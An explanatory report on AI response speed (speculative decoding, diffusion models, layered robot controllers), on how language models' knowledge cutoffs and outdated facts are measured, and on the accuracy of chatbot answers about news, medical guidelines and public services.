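The simplest way to reduce delay is to use a smaller model. An H100 can generate at most 48 tokens per second with a model of 70 billion one-byte weights, but about 480 with one of 7 billion. Storing each weight in half a byte doubles the maximum speed but makes the weights somewhat less precise. The smaller model also makes more mistakes, which is why the faster of two models lost money in Kang and colleagues' trading simulation.

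Speculative decoding keeps the large model and adds a small one that guesses ahead. The small model drafts, say, four tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes little longer than writing one token because it reads its weights only once. It accepts the guesses up to the first one it rejects and puts its own choice there. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2023), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, proved that with the right acceptance rule the output has exactly the same probabilities as the large model's own. If the large model accepts each guess with probability *α*, independently of the others, and the draft has *γ* tokens, then:

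expected tokens per pass = (1 − *α*^(*γ*+1)) / (1 − *α*)

With *α* = 0.8 and *γ* = 4, each pass of the large model yields 3.36 tokens on average. If drafting a token takes 5% as long as a pass, drafting four tokens and checking them takes 1.2 times as long as one pass, and the text appears 2.8 times as fast. Leviathan and colleagues measured gains of two to three times. The provider has to run a second model and do extra work on guesses that are rejected, so the method helps least when the text is hard to predict or the chips are already busy.

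Diffusion language models start with a block of blank or random tokens. They fill in or revise many of them on each pass, rather than writing strictly from left to right. A 200-token reply that takes 20 passes requires reading the model's weights 20 times instead of 200. In 2025 Inception Labs reported 1,109 tokens per second on an H100 for its diffusion model Mercury Coder Mini. But tokens chosen in the same pass may not fit together. If both "New York" and "Los Angeles" would suit a sentence, the model may write "New Angeles" and need another pass to fix it. A voice assistant gains less than these speeds suggest, because it may have to wait for the whole block before it can say the first word.

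Specialised chips address the memory limit directly. Cerebras builds a processor the size of a dinner plate, the WSE-3, with 44 billion bytes of memory next to the arithmetic circuits. Its stated bandwidth is 21 million billion bytes a second, about 6,000 times the H100's, but other limits keep the gain in text speed far below that. The memory is also small for its price, and the 70-billion-byte model would need two of these processors.

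### A fast controller under a slow planner

A system can also act without waiting for its slow language model, by having a fast program carry out the latest plan while the model prepares the next one or checks for mistakes. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement in HAZARD, a set of simulated fires, floods and windstorms in which an agent must rescue objects before they are damaged or destroyed.

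HAZARD normally runs on a paused clock. Zheng and colleagues made it move on by a number of frames that depends on the thinking time:

frames lost = thinking time in seconds × 30, rounded up

GPT-5 took 4 seconds, or 120 frames, per decision. A fire or flood lasts at most 1,500 frames, so twelve decisions would use up almost the whole episode, even without counting the time the agent needs to act. The score is the share of the objects' total value that the agent saves, with damaged objects counting for half their value. The table gives the average score over the three kinds of disaster.

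| Model | Seconds per decision | Score with the clock paused | Score with the clock running |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.54 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 4.00 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.94 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.83 | 0.46 | 0.11 |

When response time counted, the oldest of these models scored highest because it was the fastest. A set of fixed rules with no language model scored 0.19 whether or not time counted, higher than two of the four models.

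In the combined agent, a language model writes an ordered list of objects to rescue. The controller works through the list, and the system requests a new one only when the scene has changed enough to make the old one out of date. Meanwhile, a second model checks whether the current action still makes sense. In one fire, this check led the agent to pick up a nearby object before crossing the room. The combined agent scored 0.44 with the clock running, close to GPT-5's score with the clock paused.

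Zheng and colleagues compare the combined agent's score of 0.44 with 0.25, the best score of a language model working alone. That exaggerates the benefit of the design, because they had trained the agent's GPT-3.5 models on 1,000 demonstrations by GPT-5. The same training raised GPT-3.5's score on its own to 0.35, which is a fairer baseline. Most of the remaining gain seems to come from planning several moves at once, since the list of moves scored 0.40 without the checker. The checker helped the fixed rules much more, raising their score from 0.19 to 0.37.

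The simulated agent stands still while it waits for a decision. A real robot might keep walking, which could save time or lead it into the fire. The arrangement also works only if the fast part can do something sensible by itself.

### Robots on a production line and in a simulator

Robot designers usually divide the work similarly. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes three common layers for a humanoid: a model that understands images and text interprets the instruction, a faster vision-language-action model turns images and the resulting plan into movement commands, and a still faster controller coordinates the body. In Figure's Helix, the top layer runs seven to nine times a second, while the layer beneath it runs 200 times.

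The handover between layers can also fail. Earlier robots from the company Physical Intelligence carried out a short run of movements, stopped to wait for the model, and started the next run from rest. The pauses hurt performance because the training data had none. Computing the next run while the arm was still moving could be worse, because the new movements might not continue smoothly from the old ones.

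*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's vision-language-action model of the same name on 10 November. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), a report on a Chinese news site, describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot called Apollo 2 took metal brackets from mixed bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, with a 96% success rate. Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the robot's arms and hands, while a second model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the overall job.

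The trial shows that the divided design can work outside a laboratory. It shows less about speed, because Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long each took or how fast the line moved. In Google's own tests on more than 200 tasks, the new model finished 20% to 30% faster than its predecessor. At a 96% success rate, a robot would complete ten brackets in a row about two times in three if failures were independent, so a busy line would still need someone to handle the failures.

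General language models can direct robots if they have suitable controls. Anthropic found that its models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller trained beforehand. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, connected GPT-6 Astra to a two-armed robot whose existing controller accepted target positions or speeds for the gripper. Given three objects and two containers, the robot put the right object in the right container in 90% of 20 scenes, compared with 30% when GPT-6 Astra had written conventional control code in advance. Steering the robot directly required adjustments for latency and cost about $5 per attempt.

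In the largest recent comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave each model a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, which has 29 joints, and ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes with only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

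GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, doing sums on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart delivered by a conveyor. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any items into the washing machine. The problem seems to have been soft cloth and awkward grips rather than delay, since laundry on a chair doesn't move.

The 61 successes are hard to interpret as evidence of speed without knowing whether simulated time stopped while the model generated its output. If it did, the score measures planning, coding and dexterity, and a robot in a real kitchen might stand idle for long periods between movements. If the clock kept running, the result is stronger, but a slow model could still complete most of these tasks. For example, an abacus stays as it is until somebody moves a bead, and the test counts a sum as correct when the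 beads show the right number at the end. A robot would have much less time to react if a child ran in front of it, so it needs a fast controller that can stop it without waiting for the language model.

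## Measuring where a model's knowledge ends and which of its facts have expired

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a language model that anyone can download. OpenAI says that its training data end in mid-2024. But in *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested the model on news events and found that its knowledge declines after September 2023. When they asked the model for its cutoff, the answer was September 2021.

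A model has a stated cutoff and an effective cutoff, the date after which its knowledge of a subject measurably declines. For one OpenAI model, Pęzik and colleagues list the stated cutoff as July 2024, but OpenAI's model card gives June and its developer page gives 1 June. The stated and effective cutoffs are about nine months apart.

### How the test finds the break

LLMLagBench has 1,713 questions about events between 2021 and 2025, roughly seven for each week. The questions come from British and American news sites, and people checked that the answers could not be guessed from earlier knowledge. A typical question is who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The prompt tells the model to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know the answer. A second language model scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it agrees with the correct one. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores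 were close to those two people gave.

A program arranges the scores by the date of the event and looks for places where the average suddenly shifts. Every possible set of breaks divides the timeline into segments. In the standard version of this method, the program picks the set that makes the following sum smallest:

squared distances of all scores from their segment's average + *β* × number of breaks

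The penalty *β* stops the program from adding a break at every small change in the scores. Suppose ten questions score 2 and the next ten score 0. Without a break, the average is 1 and the squared distances from it add up to 20. One break in the middle reduces that total to zero, so the program adds it if *β* is below 20.

For gpt-oss-120b, the program found one break, in early September 2023, where the average score dropped from 0.72 to 0.19 out of 2. The share of questions the model declined rose only from 5.9% to 32.2%, so it still attempted about 68% of questions about later events. If refusals score zero, those attempts averaged 0.28 points, so most of them were wrong. After their last breaks, Grok 4 declined 77% of questions, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99%. Someone asking about recent news is much safer with a model that declines than with one that has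 a slightly later cutoff and answers anyway.

The low refusal rate also makes the measured date more believable. Developers train some models to decline questions about events after a certain date, and such a model can score zero on things it has learned. Refusals explain little of the drop here, because even if every extra refusal had replaced an answer as good as the earlier ones, the average would have fallen only to about 0.52.

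The position of the break is still approximate. Gpt-oss-120b did poorly even on events before the break (Grok 4 averaged 1.67), and a smaller version with the same stated cutoff breaks in July 2023. Some breaks may also have little to do with the individual model. Claude Sonnet 4 has an early break in February 2023, which Pęzik and colleagues suggest may mark the end of a first phase of training. But at least eleven models from nine companies break within a week of each other that month. Nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same week, so a shared cause is more likely, such as a change in the available web text or in the difficulty of the questions.

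September 2021, the cutoff gpt-oss-120b gives for itself, is the least useful of the three dates. It was the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, so gpt-oss-120b may be repeating what many web pages said about ChatGPT. OpenChat 3.5, from a different developer, gives the same date. Grok 4's answer about its own cutoff is also too early, by about a year.

### Why knowledge ends before the data do

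The best explanation of early effective cutoffs comes from an older study of models whose training data are public. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured how well each model predicted each version, using perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average of −log *p* over the tokens)

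Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each actual token, as in training. A model that gives every actual token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. The model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the month whose versions have the lowest perplexity.

The RedPajama models' training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the models were best at predicting versions of Wikipedia articles from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the data and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023.

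Old copies of pages survive deduplication, the step in which developers remove repeated text. The software often misses two versions of a page that differ only in their spacing or footnote numbers, and Cheng and colleagues found that it had also missed some exact repeats. The developers of the model FalconRW excluded Wikipedia's own site, but copies of its pages on other sites still got into the training data.

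The other cause is the age of the pages in web crawls. Developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive that repeatedly saves a large part of the web. A crawl from 2023 contains pages that were online in 2023, including copies of Wikipedia pages made as early as 2016. Developers who add the latest crawl to update a model therefore also add a lot of old text.

Developers can counter this by repeating the version they want in the training data. The Pile, a training dataset, included its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on it predicted the March 2020 versions best. Pythia models retrained without the repeats had an earlier effective cutoff. OpenAI has not published the training data of gpt-oss-120b, so outsiders cannot check whether the same causes explain the model's nine missing months.

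A third cause is that people keep writing about an event for years after it happens, so even perfectly clean data would contain less about recent events. An election in 2020 has had years of analysis, biographies and passing mentions, while an event in May 2024 would have had only a few weeks of news reports before a cutoff that June. A model's knowledge should therefore fade gradually towards its cutoff.

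The date at which a model's knowledge ends also depends on the subject. Meta's stated cutoff for Llama 3.3 is December 2023, but LLMLagBench puts the last break in the model's knowledge of news in September 2023. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, by Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), the same model's accuracy on exact financial figures fell to the level of guessing for figures from after mid-2021, ten quarters before the stated cutoff. GPT-5's knowledge of the same figures, however, lasted until the third quarter of 2024, which matches its stated cutoff.

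### How far behind recent models are

The table compares two recent models with gpt-oss-120b. Where a developer gives only a month, the gaps run from the end of it.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Gap at release | Gap on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 June 2024 | 5 August 2025 | 14 months | 30 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 months | 10 months |
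| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 months | 7 months |

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer versions of Fable and Astra, which may have later cutoffs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" separately from the training data cutoff, although both are January 2026.

Smaller models can have older training data. In June 2026, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gave a cutoff of July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, six months earlier than Fable 5's. A company that picks a small model for its speed may therefore get older knowledge.

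### Whether a model can tell what it knows

Out-of-date knowledge would do less harm if models could reliably recognise it. Qian and colleagues tested whether they can, using 2,226 dated facts about the American economy from 1999 to 2026, including inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. They were interested in backtests, in which a model predicts past prices and researchers compare the predictions with what happened. A backtest is worthless if the model has already learned the outcome.

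For most facts, the model chose between four values. A separate prompt listed each value twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess with "I do not know this value". The researchers measured accuracy on only 1,340 of the facts, leaving out those that were too easy, such as figures a model could get right by repeating the previous month's. Guessing would score about 27%.

GPT-5 answered 76% of these questions correctly but reported knowing the answer to only 38% of the full set. Where it reported not knowing, it was still right 61% of the time. For instance, it reported not knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then gave $55.51 as a guess, which was exactly right.

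The paper's title overstates the problem. Picking a price from a list of four is easier than recalling it, and a model that estimates a 61% chance of being right has some reason to answer that it doesn't know. GPT-5 also erred mostly on the side of caution. It disclaimed knowledge of almost every fact after its measured cutoff. Llama 3.3 did so for only 78% of the facts after its own cutoff, and it kept claiming knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had collapsed. The small model Qwen3-8B claimed to know 71% of all facts and got 36% right.

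The result is damaging for backtests, though. When the researchers told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the month before the event, it claimed to know the outcome 1% of the time, down from 39%, but its accuracy barely moved, from 76% to 75%. The instruction changed how the model described its answers but did not remove the leaked knowledge.

A model also needs a sense of today's date to judge whether its information is old. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a model that refused to accept that it was 2025 and kept responding as if it were being tricked. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, by van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), cites this case and measures the sense of the date directly, by asking what year it is, and indirectly, by giving the model prompts such as "In 2021 there" and "In 2022 there" and finding the year at which the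 next word becomes more likely to be "is" or "will" than "was".

In 13 base models, which developers have not yet trained to hold conversations, this switch came within ten months of the end of the training data on average. The perplexity method from *Dated Data* missed that date by 2.7 years on the same models. It finds the version of Wikipedia that a model has learned best, which can be much older than the newest text in the data.

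Even models that gave roughly the right year often gave outdated facts. Van Adrichem and colleagues also asked about 18 things that change regularly, such as the latest host of the Winter Olympics or the current prime minister of Italy, with three wordings for each. Two small base models from the OLMo 2 family gave the answer that was correct as of the end of their training data in only 4% of cases, a real but older answer in 81%, and an invented one in 15%. Conversation training made the models much more cautious. They then declined 54% of the questions, while 5% of their answers were invented and 25% were current. The models have only 1 billion and 7 billion weights, so the leading models of 2026 probably do much better, but the experiment shows how easily a model can give an old answer when its training data contain a newer one.

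### A signal of outdated facts

A model's cutoff date is a poor guide to whether a particular fact is still true, because some facts, such as the capital of France, rarely change, while others, such as a football club's coach, can change within weeks. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to tell such facts apart. They used dated records from the public database Wikidata to write 3,511 questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners. They counted a fact as outdated for a model if the answer changed between the model's cutoff and April 2026. One of the models, Llama 2, named Thomas Tuchel as the 2026 coach of Paris Saint-Germain, but the coach was Luis Enrique.

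The researchers looked for signs of outdated facts in the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it produces each token. They trained a probe, a simple formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, to give outdated facts a high score. They then tested it on facts it had not seen, using only questions about years after the cutoff so that the probe could not rely on the year itself.

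AUROC is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen outdated fact higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across six models, the probe's AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.93. Existing methods, which look for uncertainty, inconsistency or signs that an answer is false, averaged between 0.49 and 0.56. Removing the information about correctness and uncertainty from the hidden states barely changed the probe's performance, so the signal it uses seems to be separate from the model's confidence.

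The model cannot have learned about a change that happened after its training. What it can have learned is how often a post changes hands, and perhaps how long the last known holder had been there. Elbadry and colleagues tested the first of these explanations with a formula that uses no model at all:

risk that the answer has changed = 1 − exp(−*ρ* × years since the cutoff)

Here *ρ* is the number of changes per year before the cutoff. For a club that changes its coach every two years, *ρ* is 0.5, and two years after the cutoff the risk is 63%. The formula scored 0.71, better than all the confidence-based methods, but the probe scored 0.91 on the same questions. So the hidden states hold information beyond the rate of turnover, though it isn't clear what.

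### Why a formerly true answer is hard to catch

Confidence checks rely on a model being less confident when it is wrong. That is often true of invented answers, because nothing in the training data supports one name over another. But an outdated answer has plenty of support, because thousands of pages repeated it while it was true. When Elbadry and colleagues flagged answers above the 80th percentile of uncertainty, the check missed 55% of the answers that named a former holder of a post. Almost a third of these answers were given with more confidence than the typical correct one.

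Other common checks have the same weakness. If a user asks again, the model will probably give the same name. If the user looks it up, an old page will confirm it. A football fan might notice an invented name but is less likely to question Tuchel's, because he really did have the job.

The probe could help decide which answers to look up. In a simulation, the researchers could check only 20% of the answers against Wikidata. Choosing them at random would find about 20% of the outdated answers. Choosing the model's lowest-confidence answers found 45%, choosing with the turnover formula found 49%, and choosing with the probe found 63%.

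That gain is useful but leaves more than a third of the outdated answers in place. The simulation also assumes that every lookup returns the right answer, which real searches don't always do. The largest model tested had 9 billion weights. The method needs access to hidden states, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give their customers. Customers could still use the turnover formula for any kind of fact with a good record of past changes.

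### Medical guidelines that have changed

In medicine, an outdated answer can lead to the wrong treatment. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduced TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that have changed. The researchers started with more than 20,000 articles, linked successive guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic, and used language models to find the differences and write the questions. Each question offers the current recommendation, the one it replaced, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

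| Answer chosen | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Current recommendation | 70.7% | 54.9% |
| Superseded recommendation | 15.1% | 25.3% |
| Either of the two other wrong options | 2.9% | 14.0% |
| "I don't know" | 2.5% | 5.6% |
| Invalid response | 8.9% | 0.2% |

GPT-5 made fewer mistakes than the much smaller Llama model, but 84% of its wrong choices were superseded recommendations, compared with 64% of Llama's. These errors are much easier for a doctor to miss than a treatment no guideline has ever supported, because the superseded treatment may have been standard when the doctor trained.

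Accuracy fell steadily as the guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at the models' cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that people have had more time to cite and discuss established guidelines, which fits the idea that writing about a subject builds up online over time. The decline may also be gradual because a model can sometimes work out a new recommendation from trials published before it, or from the wording of the options, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the guideline was in the training data.

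The models also often failed to match recommendations to the right year. They were only about a quarter to a half as accurate on older guidelines as on current ones, which matters to anyone reviewing whether a patient received proper care in, say, 2018. Another test varied the year in the question from 2000 to 2026 to see when the model switched from the old recommendation to the new one. GPT-5 switched at the right point in under 4% of cases. Search tools changed the models' accuracy on current guidelines by between −3.2 and +5.6 percentage points, so access to newer documents did not solve the problem.

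GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. But many real questions are harder than these in one respect, because they don't mention a guideline or a year. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any action. The model relied on older American standards, which allow more lead, and its answer didn't indicate that the information might be out of date. The European Union had adopted 15 micrograms as its limit in February 2024, after the model's cutoff.

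### Updating a model after training

Developers could keep training a model on new text, but this can damage what it has already learned, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. It is also expensive for a large model. Pęzik and colleagues give these as reasons why major updates are rare.

Van Adrichem and colleagues tried three ways to update only the current year in versions of OLMo 2 with 1 billion weights: naming the year in the prompt, training the model further on text with shifted dates, and editing a small set of weights directly. They tested the prompt with 351 years and the other two methods with eight, ranging from 1988 to 2223.

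| Method | Year the model gives when asked | Year at which its verbs change tense |
|---|---|---|
| Year in the prompt | Correct for 94.6% of years | Correct for 1.7% |
| Further training on shifted dates | Within one year for all eight | Correct for one of eight |
| Editing weights for the stated year | Correct for all eight | Wrong by 5 to 203 years |
| Editing weights for verb tense | Stayed at 2022 or 2023 | Within six years for all eight |

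No method updated both. The 94.6% also depended on first training the model with a year in its prompt. Without that training, the figure was about 51%. Many chatbots receive today's date in a hidden prompt, and these results suggest that such a model may give the right date and still write about last year as if it were in the future. Larger models may do better, but not reliably. With the year in the prompt, Qwen3.5-27B always gave the right year and changed tense at the right point for 53% of years. The corresponding figures for Gemma 3 27B were 30% and 26%.

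Training on a much larger scale does move the year at which a model's verbs change tense. OLMo 2's developers trained it first on general web text and then on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection. In the smaller model, that year was 2021 after the first stage and 2023 after the second. The second stage is closer to finishing the original training than to a quick update, and the change in tense doesn't show whether thousands of separate facts changed correctly.

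Editing weights directly takes much less compute, but somebody first has to know which facts have changed and what the new answers are. A probe like Elbadry and colleagues' could flag that a club has probably changed its coach, though the new coach's name would still have to come from outside the model.

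## Chatbots asked about news and public services

Most popular chatbots can now search the web before they answer, which makes it easy to find facts such as the name of a football club's new coach. Tests on news and public services suggest that search has solved the problem of a model's cutoff for some kinds of question but not for others. Many people now depend on these answers. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) is based on a survey by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, which is the source of the figure in the title.

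### The same questions every day for ten weeks

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* gives the first results of a test that the British fact-checking charity ran in 2026. For ten weeks its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day. There were five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. The staff then scored the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. These ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. There were five criteria:

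- Factuality: are the claims accurate and in line with the evidence?
- Transparency: does the answer cite good sources, admit uncertainty and separate fact from opinion?
- Timeliness: is the information current, and does the answer warn when it may not be?
- Consistency: does the chatbot give the same answer on different days and to different wordings?
- Civic responsibility: is the answer balanced, and does it avoid spreading misinformation?

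The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately and reliably, and none repeated the false claims central to the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure.

A chatbot can give a wrong answer because the official page it relies on is out of date. Asylum seekers in accommodation that provides meals have received £9.95 a week since June 2025. Full Fact's *Scottish council corrects outdated asylum seeker support figure* (2026) reports that Stirling Council's website gave the old figure of £8.86. A chatbot that repeated this page accurately would have understated the payment by £1.09 a week, and its citation of an official source would have made the error look trustworthy.

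Several chatbots also gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. People need photo ID to vote in person in local elections in England, but not in Scotland or Wales. An answer based on the English rule could be up to date and cite a real government page, yet still discourage someone in Wales from voting.

Full Fact also found uneven sourcing and a handful of clear inconsistencies, including one model that stopped giving a coherent answer. A chatbot's answers vary partly by chance, and they can also change from day to day because the search results change or the developer updates the product.

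Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots are wrong about public services in general. But users may not notice the errors. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes research by the Open Data Institute, which warns that people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems, overlooking signs of an error or trusting the system more than their own judgement.

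### News questions in 14 languages

In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a much larger test, reported in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Twenty-two media organisations in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them, and found at least one significant problem in 45%.

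| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

An answer with a sourcing problem may still be true, because these problems include missing links and claims that the cited page doesn't support. Gemini's poor sourcing also raises the overall figure, since the other three assistants average about 34%. The four were about equally accurate, with significant factual errors or misquotations in 18% to 22% of each assistant's answers and 20% overall.

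Outdated information was one of the most common accuracy problems. Its share must be well below 20%, because that figure also covers invented quotations, misread sources and other mistakes. In late May 2025, for example, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in at least one answer, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer also included the date of Francis's death.

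The type of question made a large difference. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 47% of answers about how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake. The death toll had risen for weeks, so many articles online gave figures that were correct when published but had since gone out of date.

The test's design could have made the assistants look either worse or better than they are. Most prompts asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may have led it to older articles than an open search would have found. But the organisers had to choose the questions well in advance, so the test included fewer stories that were still developing.

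The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between the two tests, the share of answers in its sample with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, although the second test used free versions of three assistants that the BBC had first tested in paid versions. The share with significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%, and with 362 answers in the first test and 237 in the second, that drop could be due to chance.

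Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* gives figures from 2026 on 12,542 answers by four chatbots to questions about politics, the economy, health and other subjects in the news. About 30% of the answers contained a factual error, but the rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. These differences suggest that the choice of chatbot can matter a great deal. The figures don't show that chatbots have become less accurate since the EBU test, because the two tests used different questions and definitions of an error.

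### How an answer can be out of date with search on

A chatbot asked about the weekly asylum allowance first has to run a search, but it may not do so if the model's weights already hold a figure, since models are often confident about outdated facts. Gemini's answer naming Francis as pope cited no sources and suggested looking for articles about him on the Dutch broadcaster's website. It probably came from the weights alone.

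If the system does search, a current page has to rank above the old ones. Old pages often have an advantage because other websites have had years to link to them. When the BBC asked Copilot about bird flu, it used a BBC article from 2006 as its source and mentioned a vaccine trial under way in Oxford.

The model then has to work out whether the page still applies. Some pages have no date. Others have a misleading one, because a council can update a page's layout today without checking a figure from two years ago. News articles usually have a date, but they describe events as of that day, so an article may still say that a trial "is underway" long after it has ended.

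Finally, the model has to use what the search found. In May 2025, Gemini answered a question from Radio France as if Donald Trump's re-election were only a possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. Gemini apparently relied on older knowledge in its weights.

If each of these four steps works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole process works only about 81% of the time.

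Search can also fail when nobody has published the right answer yet. In an earlier trial, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors by chatbots in five months. Some chatbots gave a correct answer days later, after people had done the research, and often cited the charity's fact checks.

Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment that tested models' ability to find evidence separately from their ability to use it. Web search alone did little to help models check political claims. When researchers supplied relevant summaries from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, the best system scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 without them. The summaries often contained the verdict, which made this an easy test of reasoning, but it showed that the models could use the right evidence once they had it.

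### When an old document replaces a correct answer

Search can even make an answer worse. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed in medicine, law, software and online platforms' policies. For example, doctors once advised giving beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack, but they have since narrowed that advice for patients whose hearts still pump normally.

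The researchers first asked each question without any document. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly, then asked them again with one outdated document in the prompt. This gives:

poisoning rate = correct answers that became wrong / answers that were correct without the document

In the mildest version, the document had a heading that gave its year, and the prompt didn't tell the model to trust it. The poisoning rate was 30% for a Llama model and 37% for a Qwen model. When the prompt also told the model to "follow the dated documentation" if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. These figures come from only about 50 questions per model, but an increase this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

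Outdated documents can mislead stronger models too. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in each subject correctly, yet one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. If the prompt told the model to follow the document, as it did in the researchers' main comparison across subjects, the model was partly doing as instructed. A company that gives its chatbot the same instruction to stop it relying on old knowledge would still have this problem.

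The experiment measures what happens when the search has already failed, so these rates do not estimate how often chatbots go wrong in ordinary use. The models received a single document, while a real search usually returns several, and a newer page might have exposed the conflict.

The researchers also tested whether dates would help. For 50 of the changes, they showed four models the same old document twice, once with the question dated while the advice still applied and once with it dated after the advice had been replaced. Changing the date made little difference to the answers. But when the prompt included the date the old advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 cases when this information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. The smaller models improved less.

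A publication date alone is weak evidence that advice is out of date, since plenty of advice from 2015 is still correct. For the asylum allowance, "£8.86, until June 2025" would be much more useful to a model than "page published in 2024". But someone has to add the end date, and a council that forgot to update its figure is unlikely to have added one.

Favouring newer pages helps a little. Ahmed and colleagues gave two models sets of one current and two outdated documents, with the documents in each set ranked by both relevance and date. Ranking them this way reduced the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. The gain was small without dates, and wrong dates could push an outdated document to the top.

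In the experiments, the models relied too much on old documents, while in the Radio France example Gemini apparently relied too little on a current one. Telling a model to rely more on its sources should reduce the second error but will increase the first. No simple setting fixes both, so the model needs to assess whether each source still applies.

### Which questions search has solved

Search has largely removed the cutoff problem for questions with one widely reported answer that doesn't change from day to day or place to place. One such question is who won last month's election, since hundreds of current pages give the same name. The many correct answers in Full Fact's test are also evidence that search helps.

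Chatbots should be compared with what people would use without them. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that people learned as much about politics from chatbots as from searching the web. Someone searching the web could also have found the Stirling page and believed it.

In August 2025, ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the news 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier, according to NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources. Over that year chatbots gained web search, and the share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero. If all the remaining answers were correct, the share of correct answers rose from 51% to 65%. But among the questions that chatbots answered, the share with false answers also rose, from 26% to 35%. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the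 rate of false claims in January 2026 at just over 28%. Each audit uses only a small set of claims, so part of the change in these rates may come from the choice of claims.

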